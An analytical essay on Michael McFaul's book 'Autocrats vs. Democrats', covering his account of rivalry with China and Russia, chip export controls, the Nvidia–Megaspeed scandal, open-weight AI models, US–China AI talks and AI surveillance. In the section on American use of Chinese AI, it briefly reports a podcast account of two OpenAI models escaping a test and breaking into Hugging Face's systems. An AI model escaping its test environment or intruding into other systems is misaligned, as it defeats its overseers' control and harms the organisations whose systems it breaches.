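# Michael McFaul's "Autocrats vs. Democrats" on China, Russia and technology competition

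## The book and its explanation of the new rivalry

Michael McFaul's *Autocrats vs. Democrats: China, Russia, America, and the New Global Disorder* is about why the United States is again in conflict with two other great powers, China and Russia, and how it should respond. McFaul, a political scientist, has taught at Stanford University since 1995. He advised Barack Obama on Russia in the White House from 2009 and then, according to the Hoover Institution, served as US ambassador in Moscow from January 2012 to February 2014.

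Mariner Books published the book on 28 October 2025. In a podcast for publication day, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Understanding the Global Showdown Between Autocrats and Democrats*, McFaul said that he sent off a first draft in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine forced him to rework it. In Amanpour and Company's *Amb. Michael McFaul* (2025), he says that he had written 99% of the book by the time Donald Trump won the 2024 election, but that figure is approximate. On the podcast he also described "a lot of rewriting" of the last part from January 2025 onwards, and the excerpt in Literary Hub's *What Donald Trump's Isolationism Means For America—and the World* (2025) mentions the American bombing of Iran in June of that year. So the explanation of the rivalry mostly predates Trump's second term, while the policy chapters are partly a response to it. A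 further revision is coming, as McFaul wrote in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* in November 2026 that he was preparing the paperback.

In 1991, McFaul was a doctoral student in Moscow as the Soviet Union was falling apart. Russia's new leaders wanted to join the liberal international order, meaning the US-led alliances, trade rules and international institutions created after 1945. Three decades later, Russia is fighting the largest war in Europe since World War II, and American politicians talk of a new Cold War with China. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, McFaul wrote that he was unsatisfied with explanations that rest too exclusively on the balance of power, such as the usual one that China grew strong and a clash followed, and that he feared they would lead to bad policy.

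### Power, regime type and leaders

McFaul begins with power and gives it three chapters. To show why power matters, he said in a spring 2026 talk, UCLA's *Autocrats vs. Democrats*, that Americans need not care who governs Moldova or Kyrgyzstan, because neither could hurt them. China is far stronger than it was thirty years ago. Russia is stronger than in 1992, and McFaul thinks its army is better now than it was in 2022. When some states gain on others, confrontation often follows, and sometimes war.

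But Germany, Japan and Poland have also grown much more powerful, and McFaul does not worry that any of them will attack. He attributes this to regime type, meaning whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy. An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their leader or ruling party in free elections. He argues that every country that has threatened the United States was some form of autocracy, though he concedes that the War of 1812 against Britain is a complicated case. The three examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three countries are American treaty allies as well as democracies, and either fact might explain why they do not threaten the United States.

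Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of this difficulty. In *Five Lessons on How the World's Great Powers Compete, and Why*, McFaul says that Washington and Moscow cooperated when Russia was more democratic, and that relations with China were also better when its government was loosening its control. He acknowledges that the pattern is imperfect. In *Michael McFaul on his book "Autocrats Vs. Democrats"*, an interview with the student journalist Kim (2025), he recalled that Vladimir Putin worked closely with George W. Bush after the attacks of September 2001, when Putin was already dismantling Russian democracy.

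McFaul argues that autocrats care how other countries govern themselves because successful democratic movements set an example for their own citizens. In 2004 Ukrainians took to the streets against a falsified election and overturned it in the Orange Revolution. Putin blamed Washington, and was still complaining about it when Obama met him in 2009. He saw the Arab Spring of 2011 the same way. That December, protests broke out in Russia after officials falsified a parliamentary election. They had done so before, but this time Russians recorded the fraud on their phones and spread the evidence on social media. By McFaul's count the Moscow crowds reached 200,000, and their demands went from fair elections to a Russia without Putin. When McFaul arrived as ambassador a few weeks later, the Russian authorities accused him of having come to overthrow the government.

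McFaul argues that Ukraine alarmed Putin more than any other country because Putin holds that Russian civilisation needs a strong hand and that Ukrainians are just Russians with accents. If Ukrainians can choose and dismiss their governments, then by Putin's own logic Russians could too. Russia first invaded in 2014, after protesters in Kyiv had brought down a president friendly to Moscow. When that failed to subdue Ukraine, Putin launched the full invasion of 2022. McFaul therefore sees the spread of democracy, rather than the enlargement of NATO, as what provoked the war. This is one of the most disputed claims in the book. He applies the same reasoning to Xi Jinping. He told his UCLA audience that the sight of people in Taiwan, who share a cultural background with the mainland, practising democracy threatens Xi more than the US Seventh Fleet does.

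Some of this evidence is first-hand, since McFaul sat in meetings with Putin and heard the complaints. It is good evidence of what Putin said to Americans but weaker evidence of his motives, because a leader who wanted Ukraine for other reasons would also have found it convenient to complain about American plots.

The remaining cause is the individual leader. McFaul thinks political scientists neglect the role of leaders, and in *My Interview with The Wire China*, McFaul (2026) says five years in government strengthened his belief in its importance. He considers Putin more belligerent and more willing to take risks than others who might have come to power in 2000. He also says the same Chinese Communist Party, with the same resources, could have chosen a less confrontational general secretary than Xi, and that some of the people he has in mind are still around and still doubt the present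 course.

The claim about Xi remains a judgement, because nobody can rerun that choice. McFaul's American example is easier to examine. He points out in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Meet Our Researchers* that the distribution of power hardly changed between 2016 and 2017, yet Obama and Trump saw the world in radically different ways. Trump's first national security strategy announced an era of great-power competition, and that document prompted McFaul to write the book. Later events complicate the example. Joe Biden, who disagreed with Trump about most things, kept the harder line on China, which suggests that the policy did not depend only on who was president. Trump then dropped it in his second term and sought friendship with both Putin and Xi. McFaul does not know whether that will last.

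McFaul argues that power, regime type and leaders now combine to produce confrontation, which they have not always done. To show how this has changed, the historical chapters divide American relations with Russia and China since the eighteenth century into five eras of cooperation and conflict. On Amanpour and Company, Walter Isaacson raised the ancient historian Thucydides' view that a rising power makes war inevitable. McFaul replied that tension with China was inevitable but war was not.

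### A new Cold War, "yes and no"

McFaul answers "yes and no" when asked whether this is a new Cold War. The current rivalry resembles the Cold War in several ways. The United States and China are well ahead of other powers, differ over how to govern, and pursue their aims worldwide, and McFaul expects their contest to last for decades. The United States and Russia are also still nuclear superpowers, and Russia has a much smaller economy.

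McFaul thinks the differences matter more for policy, and the most obvious one is economic. The Soviet Union traded little with the United States, while China trades heavily with it and with nearly every other country. Some American strategists want decoupling, which means cutting the trade, investment, research or technology ties between two economies. McFaul expects a complete break to fail because other countries would keep buying from China, leaving the United States isolated and looking weak. He prefers selective decoupling, limited to areas where core security or economic interests are at stake.

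The ideological struggle has also changed. McFaul remembers Cold War classroom maps that divided nearly every country into a blue team and a red team. There were communists in America and liberals in the Soviet Union, but they did not make foreign policy. Today the Chinese Communist Party offers its political model abroad without trying to make the world communist, and it is not fighting the kind of proxy wars against American allies that killed millions in the last century. Putin does more to spread his ideology. He promotes an illiberal nationalism, hostile to what he calls the decadent West, and has won supporters in Hungary, Italy, France and the United States. As ambassador, McFaul was shocked to read a cable reporting that the Russian Orthodox Church had invited evangelical leaders from the American South to discuss their common outlook. He now says that Trump has more in common ideologically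 with Putin than with McFaul himself. Containment, the Cold War policy of stopping Soviet expansion, dealt mainly with conflict between states, so it offers little guidance for an ideological dispute among voters in the same country.

Moscow and Beijing were adversaries for much of the Cold War, and Washington could exploit the split. Now they are aligned, and McFaul believes a common fear of democratic countries and movements holds them together, although he adds that Trump's re-election has changed this a good deal. He therefore treats Europe and Asia as connected problems. He thinks a Russian victory in Ukraine would embolden Xi over Taiwan, while a stalemate would make Xi a little more cautious.

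McFaul's list in his essay for the Hoover Institution also includes middle powers such as India, Brazil and Turkey, which do not line up firmly with either side, and a free world less united than it was. He told Nawaz, Kotuby and Gold of PBS NewsHour that the biggest difference is the United States itself, which is more polarised and, in both parties, more isolationist than at any time in the Cold War. In the excerpt published by Literary Hub, he recounts Trump's tariffs of April 2025, which hit allies and adversaries alike but spared Russia, and concludes that in the world economy "the main revisionist is not Putin or Xi, but Trump."

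### How dangerous China is

McFaul wants the United States to contain China for decades, but he denies that China is an existential threat, which he takes literally to mean one that could wipe out the United States. His case has two parts, and he intends the second to hold even if the first is wrong.

The first is about intentions. Soviet doctrine called for a communist world, including America, and Moscow spent heavily on bringing it about. McFaul sees no such ambition in Xi. He says this is probably one of the most controversial hypotheses in the book, and concedes that he knows much less about China than about Russia. But even if he is wrong, and Xi and his comrades privately dream of a Marxist-Leninist California, McFaul says they lack the means to create one.

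This argument from capabilities offers reassurance about conquest or conversion but not about destruction, which is how McFaul defined the term, because China has nuclear weapons. Reassurance about destruction has to come from China's intentions and from deterrence. McFaul evidently takes deterrence seriously. In a review for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Walter Clemens reports that the book calls for a modernised American nuclear arsenal able to deter two major adversaries at once.

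McFaul thinks Americans make the opposite mistake with Russia and underestimate it because its economy is modest. Putin has used the military power he has, sending forces into Georgia in 2008, Ukraine in 2014, Syria in 2015 and Ukraine again in 2022, while Xi has not yet sent troops abroad in that way. McFaul's argument is more credible because he was already making it in the draft he finished before the 2022 invasion.

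McFaul's confidence about capabilities comes from considering the democracies' combined strength. At UCLA he said that eight of the ten largest economies are democracies, and that the figure had been nine until Russia entered the top ten two weeks earlier. This is consistent with his placing Russia eleventh in October 2025. It holds for rankings at market exchange rates, but rankings that adjust for local prices have had Russia in the top ten for years. By his count, extending the list to twenty adds only one more autocracy, Saudi Arabia. This undercounts the autocracies, because the top twenty also includes Turkey, which is rated "not free" by Freedom House, the American organisation whose democracy scores McFaul uses.

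A bigger weakness is that counting countries ignores their size and loyalties. China has the world's second-largest economy but counts as only one country of ten. India counts as a democracy, though McFaul lists it among the powers that will not take sides. He also says that the democracies have far more military power than China and Russia if they stay together, and he accuses Trump of destroying that unity. The totals therefore measure the power the democracies would have if they acted as a coalition. McFaul also told the Freeman Spogli Institute that he is less confident now than when he began the book about America's position against Chinese manufacturing and Chinese AI companies.

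McFaul still thinks exaggeration is the more likely error, based on the history of the Cold War. Americans forgot their mistakes after winning it, much as nobody remembered the mistakes after a win when he coached his son's third-grade basketball team in Moscow. He recalls reports from the 1960s and 1970s that predicted the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Washington also overrated the appeal of communism, which he blames for the McCarthy-era hunt for enemies at home and for the war in Vietnam. He says the United States did not need to fight that war, or support right-wing dictators or apartheid South Africa, to win the Cold War.

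Clemens's review for CEPA adds Iran, Guatemala, Angola and Nicaragua to the cases of overreach. It also reports McFaul's suggestion that in Indochina, Washington could have backed national self-determination and perhaps lived with an independent communist state, as it did with Yugoslavia. It is impossible to know whether that would have worked in Vietnam, but the example illustrates McFaul's fear that an inflated view of China will lead Americans to fight avoidable wars again and to treat every local quarrel as a move by the other side.

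## Chips, AI and trade with China

McFaul's fear of overreaction also shapes his policy on trade. In an excerpt from the book that he posted as Trump travelled to China in November 2026, he calls his approach to technology competition a "Goldilocks solution", somewhere between complete containment of China and complete cooperation with it. He took a similar position in 2020, when his *Cold War Lessons and Fallacies for US-China Relations Today* proposed deeper decoupling in sectors such as digital infrastructure and drug production, a wider choice of suppliers for goods such as textiles and electronic components, and continued or even growing trade in the rest. The book's version, selective decoupling, also lets trade grow where it advances American economic interests.

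### The case against a complete break

McFaul writes that a sharp or complete break with China, which several strategists close to Trump favour, would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade and do lasting damage to its competitiveness. Spread evenly, that is about $100 billion a year in an economy that produces roughly $30 trillion. Sales and output are different measures, but the comparison suggests that the figure alone will not persuade anyone who considers China a grave danger. The damage to competitiveness is probably more important, because technology companies fund much of their research from sales.

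The chip industry shows how hard economic separation from China would be. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and Taiwanese factories make them. McFaul warns that disentangling this industry alone would hurt firms in the United States and friendly countries, especially Taiwan. He also sees no gain in bringing textile or plastics production back to the United States, since American prosperity depends on moving workers into more productive jobs.

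McFaul doubts that other countries would join in, partly because of what happened in the Cold War. He recalls that Ronald Reagan could not persuade NATO allies to give up Soviet gas even after Poland's communist government crushed the Solidarity movement in 1981. China trades far more widely than the Soviet Union did. McFaul cites a 2019 McKinsey Global Institute count in which China was the largest export market for 33 countries and the largest source of imports for 65. If Chinese firms offer a developing country cheaper electric cars, cheaper AI models or money for an airport, he expects American lectures about communism to achieve little, especially if the United States offers no alternative.

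American companies use Chinese AI too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* (2026), the podcast host Sebastian Mallaby recounts that two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened.

McFaul also thinks trade makes war less likely, but does not claim it guarantees peace. Xi needs foreign markets to keep the Chinese economy growing, and Chinese factories need imported components, so an invasion of Taiwan would hurt him more than it would the leader of a self-sufficient country.

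This is in tension with another of his arguments, that because the democracies failed to isolate Russia after 2022, they would also fail with China, a much larger economy. If Russia kept trading through a war, Xi might expect China to do so too, and the prospect of lost trade would deter him less. McFaul partly concedes this when he worries about whether the world would impose effective sanctions after an invasion. Fuel is his better example, because much of China's arrives on ships that a hostile navy could stop without the agreement of China's other trading partners. McFaul's *How to Avoid War Over Taiwan* (2026), another excerpt from the book, also calls for deterrents besides trade: stockpiling weapons on the island, higher Taiwanese defence spending and continued ambiguity about how the United States would respond to an attack.

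### What McFaul would cut off

McFaul does want a complete break with China in a few areas. He would stop China from exporting fentanyl ingredients to Mexico and keep Chinese military and intelligence officers out of American universities. He also supports limiting sales to China of the most advanced chips for developing AI. The Biden administration began doing this in October 2022 through export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a license for them.

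McFaul would also end all technology transfers, investments and research collaborations that help to modernise the Chinese or Russian armed forces. He thinks American companies should not assist Chinese breakthroughs in AI or quantum computing, especially those with military uses. He endorses Biden's ban on sending data to China from internet-connected cars sold in the United States. According to *Autocrats vs. Democrats, by Michael McFaul*, a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, he treats tariffs as a last resort and objects especially to tariffs on allies.

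McFaul acknowledges that the chip controls have had drawbacks. They prompted the Chinese Communist Party to put more resources into China's own chip industry, and China responded with trade restrictions against the United States. China has considerable leverage there, and McFaul told Kim that Washington should never have let itself become dependent on China for the rare earths and other minerals used in American weapons. He accepts these drawbacks, but whether the controls justify them depends largely on how soon Chinese companies can make comparable chips, which he says less about than the specialists do.

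As well as restrictions, McFaul wants the United States to "run faster" by funding research and attracting foreign talent, instead of concentrating on holding China back. According to his 2020 article, federal spending on research and development fell from a peak of 2.1 percent of GDP in 1961 to about 0.7 percent. He accuses Trump of making matters worse by withdrawing research funds and alienating foreign students, even though immigrants founded and run some of Silicon Valley's most successful companies.

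McFaul asks the government to provide "permissive conditions" for AI companies, including those that make open models, usually called open-weight models because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights. He calls this approach the only strategy for competing with Chinese AI companies around the world, but adds that it must not benefit the Chinese army's targeting systems, the development of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, or the Communist Party's collection of data on Americans and their allies.

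A company probably could not meet the first two conditions. Once it publishes a model's weights, the Chinese army can download them as easily as a university in Kenya can. A licence may prohibit military use, but no American court can enforce it in Beijing, and DeepSeek's engineers are free to study the model and build on it. A company could release only its older models, which would help China less but also compete less well with Chinese models. The condition about data is much easier to meet, since someone who runs a model on their own computer need not send data to anyone.

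### Wider denial or freer sales

One group of critics would deny China far more technology than McFaul would. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called export controls "a new strategic asset in the US and allied toolkit" that could in time weaken an adversary on the battlefield. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article comparing today's controls with those of the Cold War, quotes this with some scepticism about the period's optimism. It also cites reports that the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and with limited yields of usable chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, sees signs that the controls are working and argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

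If McGuire is right, the case for going beyond McFaul is strong. A shortage of computing power would then be the main thing slowing China's AI, and any capable American chip would ease that shortage, even one that is no longer the best. Buyers can do much to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Supporters of denial can also answer McFaul's concession. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so the controls may have added only a little to an effort that was coming anyway.

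Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, takes the opposite view. "Export control was a failure", he said in May 2025, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. A few days later, according to Fortune (2025), Huang argued that the United States wins if the world builds on the "American stack", meaning American chips and their software. Programmers who have learned to write for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them. Under a ban, those customers buy from Huawei instead, which gives it revenue to improve its products.

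Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this, but others have made a similar argument on security grounds. *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the October 2022 controls a mistake. It argued that the United States could influence Chinese AI as long as China depended on American chips, and that cutting off the supply gave up that leverage and hastened China's independence.

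For this to work, China has to accept the dependence, and Beijing has shown little sign of doing so. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025), Tang reported that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Chen's *From Missing Name to Main Character* reported that some of Trump's advisers opposed taking Huang on a presidential trip to China in 2026 because Beijing might embarrass Trump by refusing imports of the more powerful H200. Chinese companies may want American chips more than their government would like, and smuggling cases suggest that some do. But if Beijing expects to lose its supply one day, it will pay for a domestic substitute whether or not Washington currently allows sales.

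### The H200 as a test

In *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Bateman warned that without a clear strategy Washington would do too little to curb technological interdependence or, more likely, too much. On this view, favouring a middle course is not enough, because it is hard to say exactly where the line falls. Even an article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, rejects both "naïve openness" and "blanket decoupling" and recommends "selective safeguards combined with managed interdependence". McFaul could agree with that wording, but he and the newspaper would presumably disagree about almost every actual sale.

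In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if it paid the US government 25 percent. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) described the H200 as the company's second-most advanced AI chip. McFaul supports cutting off "the most sophisticated chips," which, read literally, would allow the sale because Nvidia had a better chip. But he also says American companies must not assist Chinese breakthroughs in AI, and that rule would block the sale because AI developers buy H200s. His general test doesn't settle the question either, since the sale advances an American economic interest and may threaten a security interest, and he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. The 25 percent charge doesn't help, because it raises money without changing what the buyer can do with the chip.

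McFaul praises Biden's controls, which had kept the H200 out of China, so he would probably oppose the sale. But a licensing officer could not tell from the principle of selective decoupling that the sale should be blocked. The officer would need a threshold, such as a maximum performance per chip, a cap on the total computing power sold to China, or a rule that exports stay a set number of years behind the best American product. These thresholds would lead to different decisions as chips improve.

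The Commerce Department also has to apply the rule, and by March 2026 it had granted Nvidia licences for China. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked whether Huang's statements about smuggling influenced the decision. A week earlier, the Justice Department had brought smuggling charges against three men tied to Super Micro Computer, an Nvidia customer.

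The larger Nvidia scandal, which McFaul mentions in introducing his excerpt, centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Bragg (2026) reports in *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in about two years. Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Some American intelligence officials suspect that she worked for China's Ministry of State Security, which Beijing denies. He resigned on 12 November 2026, but Nvidia has since reinstated him. He told a Senate panel that he gave Alice Huang no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy, according to Cameron (2026) in *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony*.

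The affair also exposed a disagreement inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the entity list, which restricts exports to named companies. "But Commerce has the pen", he added (Mollman, *Nvidia scandal deals blow to Trump's tariff strategy*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December. Members of both parties have attacked the decision to loosen the chip rules while Megaspeed was already under federal scrutiny. Raw Story's *'Five-alarm fire'* (2026) reported that the scandal had strengthened lawmakers' efforts to cut off China's access to advanced chips.

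The lesson for McFaul's strategy is mostly about administration. Selective controls require officials to know who is buying, who is renting from the buyer and which department decides when departments disagree. A total ban would also attract smugglers, but it would be simpler to police because any advanced American chip found in China would be illegal. The scandal cannot settle how strict the rules should be, because supporters of denying China chips see leaks as a reason to tighten the controls, while Huang's allies can say that leaks prove the controls futile.

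### The gap between Chinese and American models

By the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the leading models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six. The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leaders, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

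McFaul was right to worry about open models. The strongest model that a developer in Brazil or Indonesia can download is now Chinese, and American companies have not yet matched it with an open model of their own.

The figures are much weaker evidence about export controls. A three-month gap might mean that the controls have failed, or that China would have caught up without them. Chinese developers may also have trained their models partly on American chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad. The comparison covers only released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. A chip shortage may also limit how many people a Chinese company can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model.

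### Cooperating with a rival

McFaul argues that Washington can compete and cooperate with China at the same time if it defines its objectives clearly, and he again draws on the Cold War. In his 2020 article, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox and negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a series of arms control agreements, while backing opposing sides across the developing world. The agreements slowed the deployment of weapons and gave each government information about the other's arsenal. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the two governments also set up a hotline between the White House and the Kremlin. McFaul cautions, however, that Washington should never treat better relations as a goal in themselves.

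This implies a rule against linkage, the tactic of making concessions on one issue a condition for progress on another. American officials would not delay talks on a shared danger because of a tariff dispute, or relax chip controls as a reward for holding those talks.

Some of his precedents fit AI better than others. Neither superpower gave up a military advantage by helping to eradicate smallpox, but the United States or China might do so by slowing AI development. Non-proliferation is a closer match, because both superpowers kept their own weapons while trying to stop others from getting them. Washington and Beijing also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the two countries can cooperate on such dangers without trust or consensus, since a model that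 helps terrorists is a threat whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), notes that international rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps.

Peter Salib rejects the rule against linkage outright. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that China will never sign an agreement to pace AI development that would leave it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. McFaul is in a weak position to object, because he values interdependence partly for the leverage it gives American leaders over China, and that leverage is useless unless they are prepared to link trade to something else. He could reply that the threat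 is best saved for the gravest case, an invasion of Taiwan, and that a government that uses it in every negotiation will teach China to do without American trade.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition itself has slowed progress towards an international framework for safe AI. If so, McFaul cannot keep rivalry and cooperation as separate as his rule requires.

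The 2026 talks between the United States and China are a partial test. Before they began, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share research (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). At a Washington summit that ended on 25 September, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by two months (Yang, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, 2026). The United States also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a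 new front*, December 2026).

The United States and China were still discussing AI during a spy scandal and a dispute over chips, much as one would expect from McFaul's reading of the Cold War. But Trump and Xi dealt with AI and the trade truce at the same summits, so outsiders cannot tell whether they kept the issues separate or traded concessions on one for concessions on the other. They have also announced little that anyone could check, whereas the arms control treaties McFaul admires set numerical limits on weapons.

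## Surveillance, political influence and a coalition of democracies

McFaul thinks the United States is also competing with China and Russia over how countries should be governed. The book has a chapter on the political ideas each exports, and the differences between the two countries' ideas help explain how he wants democracies to respond.

### What China and Russia export

The chapter on China, "Exporting Xi Jinping Thought", opens in Beijing in 2024. According to the unofficial summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Chinese contacts told McFaul that better relations required "mutual respect". When he pressed them, they said this meant Americans should accept one-party rule as legitimate and stop treating liberal democracy as a universal standard.

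China influences other countries mainly through its model of development. The model allows private companies and foreign trade, but the Communist Party directs strategic industries, plans for the long term and tolerates no rival. It can appeal to any foreign government that believes a country can become rich without free elections, even one that doesn't copy Chinese institutions. China's growth is the evidence for that belief. Beijing also offers loans and infrastructure, and trains foreign political parties. It insists that outsiders should not criticise how a state treats its own people, which suits rulers who expect such criticism.

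At UCLA, McFaul argued that China prospered by becoming more like the capitalist democracies, not more communist, and that Xi is now meddling with what worked. This argument works well against a Marxist but less well against an autocrat, because China's model already includes markets. An autocrat can accept McFaul's history and still point out that China grew rich without letting voters remove the party from power.

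McFaul considers this effort less intense than the Soviet one, and he told the same audience that it mostly leaves out Europe and America. Xi is better at protecting existing autocracies and improving China's image in poorer countries than at winning converts. Worries about debt and Beijing's habit of punishing governments that displease it further limit China's appeal.

Russia has much less money to offer than China and no economic success to advertise. What McFaul calls Putinism combines nationalism, religious conservatism and a strong ruler who keeps elections, parties and courts but removes any real competition from them. Part of its audience lives in democracies, where Putin has cultivated politicians such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Marine Le Pen in France and Matteo Salvini in Italy, while Russian state media and troll farms try to influence voters online. During the 2016 American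 election, Russian intelligence also stole and released private documents. Much of the propaganda spreads contradictory stories, without making a case for Russia, until people doubt that anyone can know the truth. Elsewhere Putin uses force, as when Russian troops helped keep Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria.

It is hard to tell how much of this works. By McFaul's account, Russian propaganda exploits existing grievances, so a nationalist party that does well might have done just as well without Moscow. He judges the effect real but limited. Recent elections suggest that illiberal leaders can be beaten. McFaul (2026), in *October 2026*, an issue of his newsletter, celebrated a student-led movement's victory over Aleksandar Vučić's party in Serbia and Brazilian voters' rejection of the Bolsonaro family. But these results do not show how much Russian help the losers had, or whether it mattered.

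### AI and the surveillance state

The book appears to say little about digital authoritarianism, meaning autocrats' use of surveillance, censorship and data collection to control people, and their export of those tools. The summary on Pedro Doria's wiki lists surveillance and digital control among the techniques that foreign politicians can learn from the Chinese Communist Party. It also mentions the risk of political pressure on TikTok and the doctrine of "cyber sovereignty", which Beijing and Moscow use to justify state control of information. In his policy proposals, McFaul also raises a concern about Chinese data collection, including from connected cars. None of this explains who buys Chinese surveillance equipment or what it does for them.

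The omission matters because McFaul relies on popular movements to challenge autocrats. If autocrats could use AI to identify the organisers of a movement like the Orange Revolution before protests began, democracies would have fewer such movements to support.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI cannot do this reliably. They accept that digital surveillance can chill speech, identify opponents and help a regime repress more people, at least in the short run. Their doubts concern prediction. A system that scores people for political risk needs a threshold above which the authorities act. Raising the threshold spares more harmless people, whose mistreatment provokes a backlash, but it also misses more real threats. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that more data or better engineering will not remove it.

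The problem is worse because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of ten million could organise a major protest, and a system flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so more than 99 percent of its flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 10,000 but miss half the organisers.

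China is the main example in Anastasopoulos and Lian. Since March 2022 its internet regulator has required major platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization", and to update the entries when the systems change. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the first companies listed. Anastasopoulos and Lian see these rules as evidence of a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate. Beijing judges local officials partly by whether they prevent unrest, so they have reason to crack down early and manipulate their figures. Citizens adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. If the crackdown goes too far, Beijing abruptly loosens it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash".

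Their most vivid case is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country, and people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained nothing to censor. On 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of the restrictions.

This is better evidence of whiplash than of the limits of AI. Officials locked down whole neighbourhoods, so the anger and economic strain would have built up even if no algorithm had scored anyone. The register is also ambiguous evidence, because Beijing would want to supervise algorithms whether they worked well or badly.

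The argument about engineering also needs qualifying, because a more accurate system can raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer threats, even though it still has to trade one against the other. False alarms also do a regime less harm when it responds by deleting a post or sending a police warning than when it arrests someone. The study gives good reasons to doubt that AI can make a dictator safe, but it doesn't rule out that AI makes most dictators safer than they were.

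One recommendation for democratic activists is to challenge the "panopticon bluff", the impression that the state sees everything. People who believe it will censor themselves even where the surveillance technology is poor. Foreign supporters of democracy could help correct that impression at little cost.

### Cold War successes to copy

To help democrats, McFaul wants Americans to repeat what worked in the Cold War, beginning with alliances, while remembering the mistakes they made. The Soviet Union had nothing as good as NATO, and he regards allies as the main American advantage over China and Russia today. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, he wants NATO members to spend more and draw closer to Ukraine, and wants Japanese and South Korean industry to help make up for America's limited shipbuilding capacity. In the longer run he hopes for more formal security institutions in Asia, including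 something like the Helsinki process, the 1970s talks between the Soviet bloc and the West on security and human rights.

At UCLA he also suggested amending the NATO treaty through a deal in which members would promise not to invade one another and would agree in advance on American rights to use bases and airspace. McFaul admitted that it seems absurd to need the promise not to invade, but Trump's threats to take Greenland from Denmark prompted it. The provision on bases and airspace came from the 2026 war with Iran, during which some allies reconsidered American access to their bases. The allies might find this provision hard to accept, because Trump started that war without consulting them and a standing right to use their bases would take away one of their few ways to object.

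McFaul bases his case for military spending on another Cold War success, the avoidance of direct war between the superpowers. He wants larger stocks of munitions, cheap drones of the kind that Ukraine uses, and nuclear forces, especially on submarines, that could survive a first strike. He agrees that the United States must spend more than in previous years, but calls a proposed budget of $1.5 trillion "crazy". In his review for CEPA, Clemens expects critics to object that McFaul's programme would lead to another pointless arms race. McFaul's answer is to combine the buildup with arms control, as Washington eventually did with Moscow.

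The economic lesson is that America outperformed the Soviet Union and shared the benefits with its friends. McFaul thinks Trump made a serious mistake in 2017 by withdrawing from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that excluded China, because the United States gave up a chance to write the region's trade rules. He wants democracies to form closer trade and technology clubs and offer poorer countries an alternative to Chinese loans. China has an advantage here because its institutions rarely force countries to choose sides. A government can borrow from both Beijing and the World Bank, and a club that demanded loyalty would probably lose members.

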